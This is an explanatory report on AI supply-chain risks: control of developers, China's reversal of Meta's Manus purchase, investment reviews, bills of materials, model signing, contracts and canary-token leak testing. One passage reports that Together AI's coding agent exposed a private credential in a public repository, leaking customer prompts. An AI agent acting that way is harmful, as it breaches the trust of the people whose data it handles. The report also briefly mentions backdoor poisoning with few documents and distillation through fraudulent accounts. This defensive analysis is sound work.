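The strongest objection to these defences is that they also protect the people already in charge. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If the founders made bad decisions, investors could sell their shares or sue, but they could not replace the founders.

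Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, with little success. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with unequal votes outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms. The performance figures measure shareholder returns, not whether a company kept its promises to the public.

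SpaceX is a more direct example of the risk. Musk controls the votes there, and no outsider could have stopped him from merging xAI into it. Anthropic divides power between seven founders and a separate trust, so one founder who changed their mind could not redirect the company. The trust can also replace a majority of the directors if they neglect the mission.

But the two sides are not fully independent. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that receives advance notice of new trustees. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements they can't revoke, according to Rijo. Both arrangements give the founders more influence than the table of share classes suggests, although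 advance notice doesn't include a veto and the charities' votes matter little while Class F exists.

The founders' power ends when most of them leave, because Class F then disappears, but the trust's share has no expiry date. A later group of trustees with different views could spend decades choosing directors and successors who agreed with them, and once the founders' share had gone, investors would have no obvious way to remove them.

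## Governments that block foreign purchases: Meta and Manus

Special share classes can stop a buyer only if the company's leaders oppose the sale. Manus, which has Chinese founders and makes AI agents for tasks such as market research and coding, agreed in December 2025 to join Meta. Four months later, the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the purchase, although Meta is American and Manus was based in Singapore.

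### A Chinese start-up that moved abroad

Engineers at a Beijing company called Butterfly Effect built the first version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A Singapore company of the same name followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

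Chinese technology companies sometimes relocate like this to cope with conflicting Chinese and American restrictions, as O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains. Since January 2025, for example, US rules have limited American investment in some Chinese AI companies.

Meta and Manus never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta told the newspaper Nikkei Asia that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. This promise addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but it probably made the sale look worse in Beijing, because China would lose the company completely.

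### How China claimed authority over the deal

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess Meta's purchase of Manus under its rules on exports, data transfers and investment. In March the authorities reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from travelling. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes this as a ban on leaving China, but Chambers, citing the Wall Street Journal, calls it advice, not a formal ban. The ministry said it knew nothing about the matter.

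The order came on April 27 from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. It was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Chinese law allows no appeal. O'Melveny says it was the first order to undo a completed deal under China's 2021 security review rules.

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how those rules work. A foreign investor must notify the office before taking control of a business in an important sector, which can include internet services and "key technologies". Control usually means more than half the shares, but a smaller stake is enough if it gives the investor material influence over decisions, staff, finance or technology. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days. The office can then approve the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. It can also review a deal that nobody reported.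 If it prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties must reverse it.

It is harder to explain why the purchase of a Singapore company counted as investment in China. The law covers "indirect" investment, and the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company. Chambers infers that officials treated the product, technology and team as one continuing Chinese project that had changed only its legal address. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025, which supports this reading. But the order doesn't specify how strong a connection to China must be, so other start-ups that have moved out of China can't tell whether their sales could also be blocked.

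The NDRC's choice of law is easier to understand. O'Melveny points out that rules on technology exports and data transfers can't reverse a change of ownership. Competition law can, but officials would have had to produce evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasoning.

Zhou thinks the transfer of AI technology was a central concern. But there is little public evidence that the technology itself was under export control. The entry on China's control list that Chambers examined covers speech and AI interaction technology only if it is designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Chambers also sees the order as a warning to other founders who might build a product in China and then sell it abroad. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* mentions another theory, that Beijing wanted a bargaining chip before a summit with President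 Trump. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* that the NDRC has denied ever requiring technology companies to refuse foreign money.

### Separating Manus from Meta

By the time of the order, Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products. Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore office, and Meta had paid earlier investors including Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 凤凰网科技's *Meta开始撤销收购Manus* (2026).

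At the start of June, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems. It also told its own employees to move their Manus projects onto Meta's systems and not to start new ones (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). This stopped further sharing, but the companies' public statements don't explain what Meta did with any code it had already copied.

The separation affected customers in August. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced on August 11 that Manus would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company, citing regulatory requirements in jurisdictions it didn't name. Affected users had 12 days to back up their data and then lost access for two days. Those who had joined before the purchase kept their accounts but lost the work they had done since, unless they had saved it. According to Manus' *Service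 Change Overview* (2026), accounts opened after the purchase were deleted and could be restored only from a backup. Manus cancelled and partly refunded subscriptions that affected users had started under Meta's ownership.

The founders sought about $1 billion to buy the company back, and in July Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*). On October 8 Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million and was independent again. *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, names the Chinese firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which Meta had paid for their shares, also took part.

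The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*), about twice the usual estimate of what Meta paid. Annualised revenue had reportedly reached $500 million by June, so the dispute did not stop the business from growing. At the end of 2026, Manus remains independent and does not expect to begin a Hong Kong listing before 2027.

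### How American and British reviews work

The US equivalent is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business, however small the shareholding. Since 2018 it has also covered stakes that don't give control, if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Such a stake counts if it brings a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in sensitive decisions.

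Most filings are voluntary, but buyers must file in advance for some deals involving export-controlled technology or a substantial foreign-government interest. After a full filing, CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal and another 45 to investigate. It weighs the threat from the buyer, the weaknesses of the US business and the possible consequences for national security. It can clear the deal or negotiate conditions, such as keeping data in the United States or appointing approved directors. If it sees no acceptable solution, it refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

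Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, relies more on fixed thresholds. If a company does specified work in a sensitive sector such as AI, a buyer must get approval before its shares or votes in the company pass 25%, and again at 50% and 75%. Ministers can also call in other deals that give a buyer material influence over a company, or control of assets such as designs and software. They then have 30 working days to assess the deal and can extend this by 45.

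| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Foreign | Foreign and British | Foreign |
| Possible outcomes | Clearance, conditions, prohibition or forced sale | Clearance, conditions, prohibition or reversal | Clearance, conditions, prohibition or reversal |
| Review after closing | Yes, with no fixed deadline if CFIUS never cleared the deal | Yes, usually within five years of closing and six months of ministers learning of it | Yes |
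| Court challenge | Not to the president's decision itself, but a company can challenge an unfair procedure | Judicial review | None |

All three governments can therefore undo a completed purchase. In Britain, a deal that needed approval and closed without it is legally void. Ministers have also reversed a deal that closed before the Act took effect. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, took full control of a Welsh chip factory in July 2021, and in November 2022 the government ordered it to sell at least 86% of the factory.

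Undoing a foreign purchase can take years, as a US case shows. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the US video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. ByteDance went to court, Congress passed a separate law in 2024, and a new joint venture reduced ByteDance's stake to below 20% only in January 2026. Manus, by contrast, was independent again within six months of China's order.

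Leverage probably explains much of that difference. Manus's founders faced pressure in China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. ByteDance could challenge the US government in American courts, where Congress and the government had to explain their reasons. Chambers finds that the Chinese process makes the outcome clear but discloses much less about the reasons.

### Transfers that escape review

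The biggest gap concerns domestic buyers. CFIUS had no role when SpaceX bought xAI, and it would have none if an American billionaire bought a frontier developer to drop its safety commitments. The British Act does cover domestic buyers, but only on national security grounds. Foreign regulators may still object to a domestic purchase for their own reasons. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, on competition grounds after US officials had largely accepted it.

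A foreign fund could also buy 5% of a US developer without review if it received no board seat, technical information or say in sensitive decisions. Several funds from one country could each do the same. None would control the company, but together they might hold enough of it that it would not risk offending them. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI was a domestic deal, but it shows how the thresholds differ. The shares Meta bought carried no votes, yet under the British Act a stake of that size in a company doing the specified AI work would have needed approval, because the Act counts shares as well as votes.

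A company can also obtain people and technology without buying a business, as Google did when it hired Windsurf's leaders. If a foreign company made a similar deal with a US developer, CFIUS would first have to decide whether the deal amounted to buying a business. Britain has more power over licences, and in 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But that power does not cover a researcher who changes jobs. Export controls may restrict what the researcher passes on, though officials would have trouble detecting a violation.

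None of these reviews applies to weights that a developer has published, since a foreign government can download them without buying anything. A US export rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted published weights. The government dropped the rule that May.

### Anthropic's ownership rule for customers

A developer can also restrict foreign access by choosing its customers. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. On September 5, 2025, it extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly.

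How to count indirect ownership can be disputed. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 80% of a start-up. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 48%, just under the limit, but it can direct the full 80% because it controls the holding company. Anthropic's broader reference to control would probably cover this case.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if they operate abroad. Their use of Claude could contribute to military projects. They could also train competing models on Claude's answers, a practice known as distillation. Unlike CFIUS, Anthropic doesn't need to find that a particular customer is dangerous, and the customer has no right to a hearing.

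An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Critics argued that it would push customers towards Chinese models, and the Chinese developer Zhipu quickly offered to help Claude's users switch. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind that month, attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to Anthropic's statements about China.

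The rule is also hard to enforce against customers who lie. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. An ownership test lets Anthropic close such accounts, but only after it finds out who is behind them.

Manus co-founder Ji Yichao said in 2025 that the product ran partly on Claude. If Chinese companies now own more than half of Manus, Anthropic's rule would bar it from using Claude, even though it still operates from Singapore.

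## Practices proposed to manage the risks

Most organisations that build or use AI can keep records of what they depend on, negotiate better contracts, arrange a second supplier and check whether suppliers keep their promises. They usually can't block the purchase of a company, as governments can, or refuse customers because of their ownership, as a developer like Anthropic can.

| Practice | Failures it addresses | Main cost | Who must cooperate |
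|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Corruption, withdrawal | Staff time to write and update it | Every supplier upstream |
| Model signing | Corruption after training | Little money, but careful handling of keys | The publisher signs and each user checks |
| Provenance records and public summaries | Corruption | Tracing old sources, revealing trade secrets | Dataset publishers and developers |
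| Second supplier | Withdrawal, change of control | Building and testing everything twice | The second supplier |
| Tested exit plan | Withdrawal, change of control | Staff time, some disruption | Mainly the customer |
| Limits on what a vendor receives | Leaks, change of control | Slower work with less context | The vendor |
| Audit rights | Corruption, leaks | Auditors' fees | The supplier and its subcontractors |
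| Change-of-control clause | Change of control | A higher price or a longer negotiation | The supplier |
| Escrow (a third party keeps a copy) | Withdrawal | Fees, and another copy to protect | The supplier and the third party |
| Planted credentials | Leaks | Little money, but constant monitoring | Nobody else |

A customer can carry out several of these practices largely on its own. Preventing corruption is harder because organisations several steps upstream must do most of the work, and they may gain little from it.

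### What a bill of materials for a model contains

The two main formats for a bill of materials are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. Sheh and Geappen explain that both have since added fields for a model's training datasets, provenance, licences and integrity. They compare a bill of materials to the ingredients list on food, and a model card, the description often published with a model, to the nutrition label.

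In an invented example, a firm called Northgate takes a free model, OpenBase-7B, trains it further on doctors' letters and sells the result to hospitals as LetterDraft. A short entry for LetterDraft might look like this.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 field | CycloneDX field | Northgate's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | name, packageVersion | name, version | LetterDraft 2.1 |
| Supplier | suppliedBy | supplier | Northgate |
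| Hash of the weights | verifiedUsing | hashes | SHA-256: 3f9a…c27e |
| Original model | descendantOf | ancestors | OpenBase-7B, version 1.0 |
| Training data | trainedOn | datasets | 40,000 letters from two hospitals, 2019–2024 |
| Licence | hasDeclaredLicense | licenses | Commercial |
| Known limits | limitation | technicalLimitations | Not tested on letters about children |

The AI profile in SPDX also has fields for training methods, explainability and energy consumption. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to filling in such fields for models and datasets.

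If someone discovered a backdoor in OpenBase-7B, a hospital could search its bills of materials for that name and find LetterDraft, even though the hospital had never dealt with OpenBase's publisher. Bills of materials also help when a supplier withdraws. When US agencies had to stop using Claude in 2026, a complete set would have shown them many of the places where they depended on it.

However, Northgate can only record what it knows. If OpenBase's publisher never disclosed its training data, LetterDraft's entry will leave out most of the text used to train the model.

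### How complete the records are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest test so far. The researchers collected the records of 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used an OWASP tool to generate a CycloneDX bill of materials for each model from the information its publisher had put on the site. They left gaps unfilled because they wanted to know what a customer would find.

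Every bill contained the fields that the format requires, but those fields cover only the minimum needed to identify a model, and software can fill them in without the publisher's help. Information a hospital would want, such as limitations, safety risks and training data, was mostly sparse or missing. A bill can therefore pass a format check with little of this information.

These were also the more popular models, about 3% of the total, so the rest may well be worse documented. Because the researchers generated the bills themselves, the study doesn't measure how many publishers produce one voluntarily. The SPDX project, which has an interest in promoting AI bills, acknowledged in *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) that adoption had been slow and that many were incomplete or inaccurate. Bills for ordinary software have existed for much longer, yet *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites interviews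 and a survey of professionals that found limited adoption there too, although another study found growing use on GitHub.

A bill of materials can have every field filled in and still be inaccurate. The Data Provenance Initiative found wrong licence labels on Hugging Face, and a tool that copies one of them will record the wrong licence.

### Signing a model

A signature lets a user check that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. It relies on a pair of keys, a private one that the publisher keeps secret and a public one that anyone can have.

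1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file in the model and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
2. It hashes the manifest and combines the result with the private key to produce a signature.
3. The publisher releases the model together with the manifest and the signature.
4. The user's software checks the signature with the public key, recalculates the hash of every file and rejects the model if anything fails to match.

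The arithmetic works even with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the manifest's hash is 4. The publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The user calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the model, its hash would differ and the check would fail. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real keys of this type have hundreds of digits. Newer kinds of signature use other arithmetic for the same purpose.

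The user also has to know who owns the public key. Sigstore, a free signing service, handles this by issuing a certificate that lasts only minutes and ties the key to an account the publisher has logged in to. It records each signature in a public log, where the publisher can check for signatures it didn't make. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models this way in April 2025, and Nvidia has signed the models in its public catalogue since that spring.

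A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly these files, but not that the model learned from sound data. If Northgate's training data contained a few hundred poisoned letters, the firm would sign the resulting model in good faith and every hospital's check would succeed. Signing is also of little use to customers who access a model over the internet, since they never receive the weights and so can't check them.

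Signatures also don't help if an attacker controls the machine that automatically builds, signs and publishes the software, as a security commentator quoted by VentureBeat pointed out. LiteLLM's malicious release in October 2026 came out through the company's own release process, so a signature added there would have looked genuine. In a related incident, a self-spreading program called the TanStack worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices, and OpenAI then replaced the certificates used for signing. OpenAI was already rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, but those two devices hadn't received them.

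Some researchers want to sign the training process as well as the finished files. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, software environment and hashes while a model trains and then signs the record. Other systems use special hardware to produce this kind of evidence, so that users don't have to trust the developer's account. Such evidence could prove which dataset a model was trained on, which would be an advance, but someone would still have to establish that the dataset was sound.

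### Provenance standards and public summaries

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, published standards for the record that should accompany a dataset. The fields cover where the data came from, how and when it was collected, who holds the rights, whether people consented and what the buyer may do with it. IBM reported that using the standards more than halved the time it took to approve outside data. The buyer saves that time, but much of the work falls on the seller. A broker selling a bankrupt company's emails could fill in every field and still have no consent from the people who wrote them.

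The European Union has made some disclosure compulsory through the AI Act, which requires summaries of training data. In the template that the European Commission published for these summaries in July 2025, the developer identifies itself and its model, lists its data sources, and explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It must name the large public datasets it used and, for web pages it collected itself, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template requires much less detail about private datasets, to protect trade secrets.

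The template is more useful to copyright owners than to customers worried about poisoning. A newspaper can check whether its site is listed, but the template doesn't show which pages the developer took, when, or in what version. Those details matter to customers because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. AIAL also found that even the required information is often missing. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so better enforcement may make the summaries more complete.

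### Official and industry guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and its partners, including agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, issued joint guidance on securing AI data. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing each approved revision of a dataset, encrypting stored data and controlling who can change it. It also recommends that dataset publishers certify that they know of no malicious content in the data, and that companies offering ready-made models give similar assurances about their training data.

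Such a certificate gives a buyer someone to hold responsible, and possibly to sue. It is weaker as evidence that there is no poisoning, because a publisher that never looked for any can truthfully say it knows of none. The buyer would learn more by asking what the publisher searched for and how.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a catalogue of supply-chain risks and matching controls in June 2025. It covers data, models, infrastructure and applications. It is mainly useful as a checklist, since members don't have to adopt the controls and nobody reports whether they have.

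Sherman suggests a simpler rule, "Know Your Supplier", drawing on experience in finance and export control. Under this rule, an organisation identifies everyone who supplies its data, models and software interfaces, and makes sure they have suitable protections against both ordinary theft and AI-specific attacks. Existing standards don't cover poisoning and backdoors well, so for these he recommends following new research on filtering data and testing models.

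Sheh and Geappen offer organisations without AI experts a way to find out whom to ask. They divide the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and list the roles within each, such as creating, compiling and hosting a dataset. One company may fill several roles. An organisation can go through the list in an afternoon without a research budget, and it is useful to learn even that a dataset's creator is unknown.

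### A second supplier

Organizations usually protect against losing a supplier by having another. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). That is about 53 minutes a year, compared with about 88 hours for one supplier alone.

The result is very different if both suppliers run on the same host. Let *h* be the share of time the host is down and *q* the chance that a supplier fails for its own reasons while the host is working. Both suppliers are then down at the same time for a share *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*² of the time. In the table, each supplier is still down 1% of the time in total, and only the amount of that downtime caused by the host changes.

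| Host down | Both suppliers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| No shared host | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 0.5% of the time | 0.50% | 44 |
| 1% of the time | 1% | 88 |

If the host causes a tenth of each supplier's failures, joint failures are eleven times as common as the simple calculation suggests. If it causes half, they are fifty times as common. A customer wouldn't notice this by comparing the two suppliers' availability records, because each supplier's failure rate is 1% in every row.

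Besides a host, suppliers can share a model or a testing vendor. In June 2026 every cloud company selling Claude Fable 5 lost it at once. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the testing vendor Irregular has since called the escaped security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta a single issue, which makes a common cause more likely. Irregular told the four developers in late July, but they disclosed the incidents separately, with Google last, so for weeks a customer could not have known that its main supplier and its backup had the same problem.

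A second supplier costs money even when nothing goes wrong. For a company that would lose $50,000 a day, a repeat of the 19-day shutdown would cost $950,000. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance of a repeat each year, its expected loss is $47,500 a year, and it should hesitate to spend much more than that each year on a backup unless a $950,000 loss could ruin it.

A backup model may not work if nobody has tested it, because two language models can respond differently to the same instructions. A customer who switches therefore has to rewrite prompts and recheck results. To prepare for this, a customer with a tested exit plan keeps a few hundred typical tasks with known good answers, runs them on the second model every month and sends that model a small share of real work. The customer also names the people who can order the switch and keeps its own data in a form that another supplier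 can read. Without such preparation, an exit can take months, as the Pentagon's move away from Claude did.

### What to put in a contract

The most reliable way to prevent a vendor from leaking information is to withhold it. A developer can divide a sensitive project among several vendors, hide which product the work is for, issue access keys that expire within hours and require vendors to delete material by a fixed date. Such limits could have reduced what the Mercor and Fireworks breaches exposed. However, specialists who don't know what an answer is for will find it harder to judge, which lowers the quality of their work, and each additional vendor is another place where part of the project can leak.

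Audit rights let a customer inspect a supplier's security and records, or send someone to do it. A developer could use them to find out whether a data vendor checks workers' identities or whether graders have enough time for each task. A commentary for RUSI points out that end-users may lack both the bargaining power to demand audit rights and the technical visibility to benefit from them, while each supplier can reasonably say that it is only one link in a longer chain. It concludes that trust is often assumed and not verified. A small company that buys access to a frontier model on standard terms has almost no chance of auditing the provider.

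A change-of-control clause lets a customer end its contract when the supplier gets a new owner, or at least requires the supplier to warn the customer. A clause that applied only when someone bought a majority of the votes would have missed Meta's stake in Scale AI and Google's deal with Windsurf. Better wording would cover any stake bought by a named competitor, an exclusive licence, and the departure of the supplier's leaders to a competitor. It would apply when a deal is signed rather than when it is completed, and would let the customer stop sending new material immediately and demand that the supplier delete the old. Suppliers will resist, with some reason, because a company is harder to sell if every large customer can leave.

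Escrow protects a customer whose supplier goes out of business. The supplier deposits a copy of its code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually bankruptcy or the end of support. A deposit for an AI product would need the weights, the software that runs them, the system prompts and instructions for assembling them. The agent should try running the deposit, since one missing file could make it useless.

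Escrow is sensible for a small firm like Northgate, but a frontier developer is very unlikely to agree to it. Its weights may be worth billions of dollars, the escrow agent would become an obvious target for thieves, and a released copy might lack the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The customer would also need enough chips to run the model. Escrow wouldn't have helped foreign customers in June 2026 either, because giving them the weights would have breached the government's order at least as clearly as letting them use the model.

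### Europe's rules for banks' suppliers

Banks also depend on a few technology companies, and the European Union has turned many of these practices into law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of all its technology contracts and assess whether it relies too heavily on one supplier. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must allow the firm and its regulators to access, inspect and audit the supplier, and the supplier must keep the service running for a transition period if the firm leaves. The firm needs a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. It must also be able to end a contract if the supplier's situation changes materially, which could include a change of owner.

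The law solves part of the bargaining problem that RUSI describes. A cloud company that could refuse one bank's request for audit rights can't easily refuse every bank in Europe. Banks may also share the cost of an audit, so that a supplier with hundreds of financial customers doesn't face hundreds of inspections.

European regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. None of the 19 was mainly an AI model developer, although several sell access to models.

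Even banks, which are used to regulation, have struggled to keep good records. In a voluntary trial in 2024, about a thousand financial firms submitted registers of their own contracts, and only 6.5% passed every data-quality check. Half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so most of the mistakes were probably fixable. A bill of materials for a model, however, requires information about other parties' data, several steps up the supply chain.

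DORA would need changes to work for AI. A firm writing an exit plan for a database can assume that another database will return the same records, but another model won't return the same answers. A supplier also can't honour the guaranteed transition period if a government orders its model off the market overnight, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June. DORA only partly addresses corruption, because its audits concentrate on security and continuity, and no audit method can yet certify that a large model has no backdoor.

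### Two million planted secrets

A customer normally cannot see whether a supplier keeps the privacy promises in its contract. In 2026 the security company Dragos tested this with canary tokens, which are false secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on November 19.

From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and unique credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Any attempt to use a key therefore showed which prompt someone had read, when Dragos had sent it and which service had received it.

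*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at least three hosting companies were leaking customers' data and didn't know until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Within hours they were testing some of these keys, looking for further credentials and attempting to create user accounts for themselves. Real customers' requests passed through the same machines, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

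In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention, which means the host should not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The host has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, and an intruder can read it then.

Other leaks happened without an intruder. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to whichever reseller is cheapest. Resellers could keep the prompts by turning on logging, and those Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. Dragos also found that one Chinese AI developer's systems had visited the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection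 or zero retention.

A visit to a link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than an attempt to use a stolen key. Dragos also recorded large US providers returning to links. On November 24 the Chinese developer MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had extracted and stored links from some requests and automatically opened some of those links. It said that, apart from the links being opened, it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. But the system kept information from requests whose senders had asked it to keep none, and opening a private link can expose a document or trigger an action.

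### OpenRouter's response and the limits of the test

Many customers reach these hosts through OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one interface and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Three days after Dragos's results came out, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection to one model). Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution.

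OpenRouter is adapting the method to test providers continuously, and is checking whether any of them forward requests to third parties. An endpoint has to pass validation to regain its status. This response is sensible, and stronger than most individual customers could demand. But by December 1 OpenRouter still had not named the three providers, so a customer who used one of them through another service might not know it was among the three.

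Together AI, one of the companies on OpenRouter's list of provider announcements, has published an unusually specific explanation of how its customers' prompts leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had kept samples of customers' prompts from June and July for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that private store in a public code repository. Someone used the credential to download the samples, which included five credentials that security researchers had planted.

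The method detects only thieves who act on what they read. A competitor who only studied the prompts would leave no trace, so three breaches is a minimum. Detection also depends on the number of prompts planted. If a host leaks a share *f* of its requests and a thief tries a share *u* of the keys, the chance that *n* planted prompts expose the leak is 1 − (1 − *fu*)ⁿ. With one request in a thousand leaking and half of the keys tried, 1,000 prompts would give a 39% chance of detection and 5,000 would give 92%. The formula assumes a steady leak, but the October thefts came in short bursts, which a single week of testing could easily have missed, however many prompts it used.

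Dragos recommends that developers plant a few false keys among their own data, which a single company can do at very little cost. An alarm from one of these keys proves that something has leaked, but the lack of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing has. Dragos also advises customers to choose their hosts themselves and avoid reseller marketplaces, because every company that handles a request can read it.

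Hardware protection reduces the number of people who can read a prompt, but it has failed too. Some hosts offer a confidential mode, in which the processor hides requests from whoever operates the machine. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the free software that ran models on the company's servers. On November 8 the intruder could have seen requests as one server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

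The remaining option is for the customer to run an open model on its own machines. This keeps the prompts on its premises, but the customer has to secure the software itself, which may well be SGLang. The cheapest complete computer on Dragos's list for this purpose costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams this option makes sense only for the most sensitive work.
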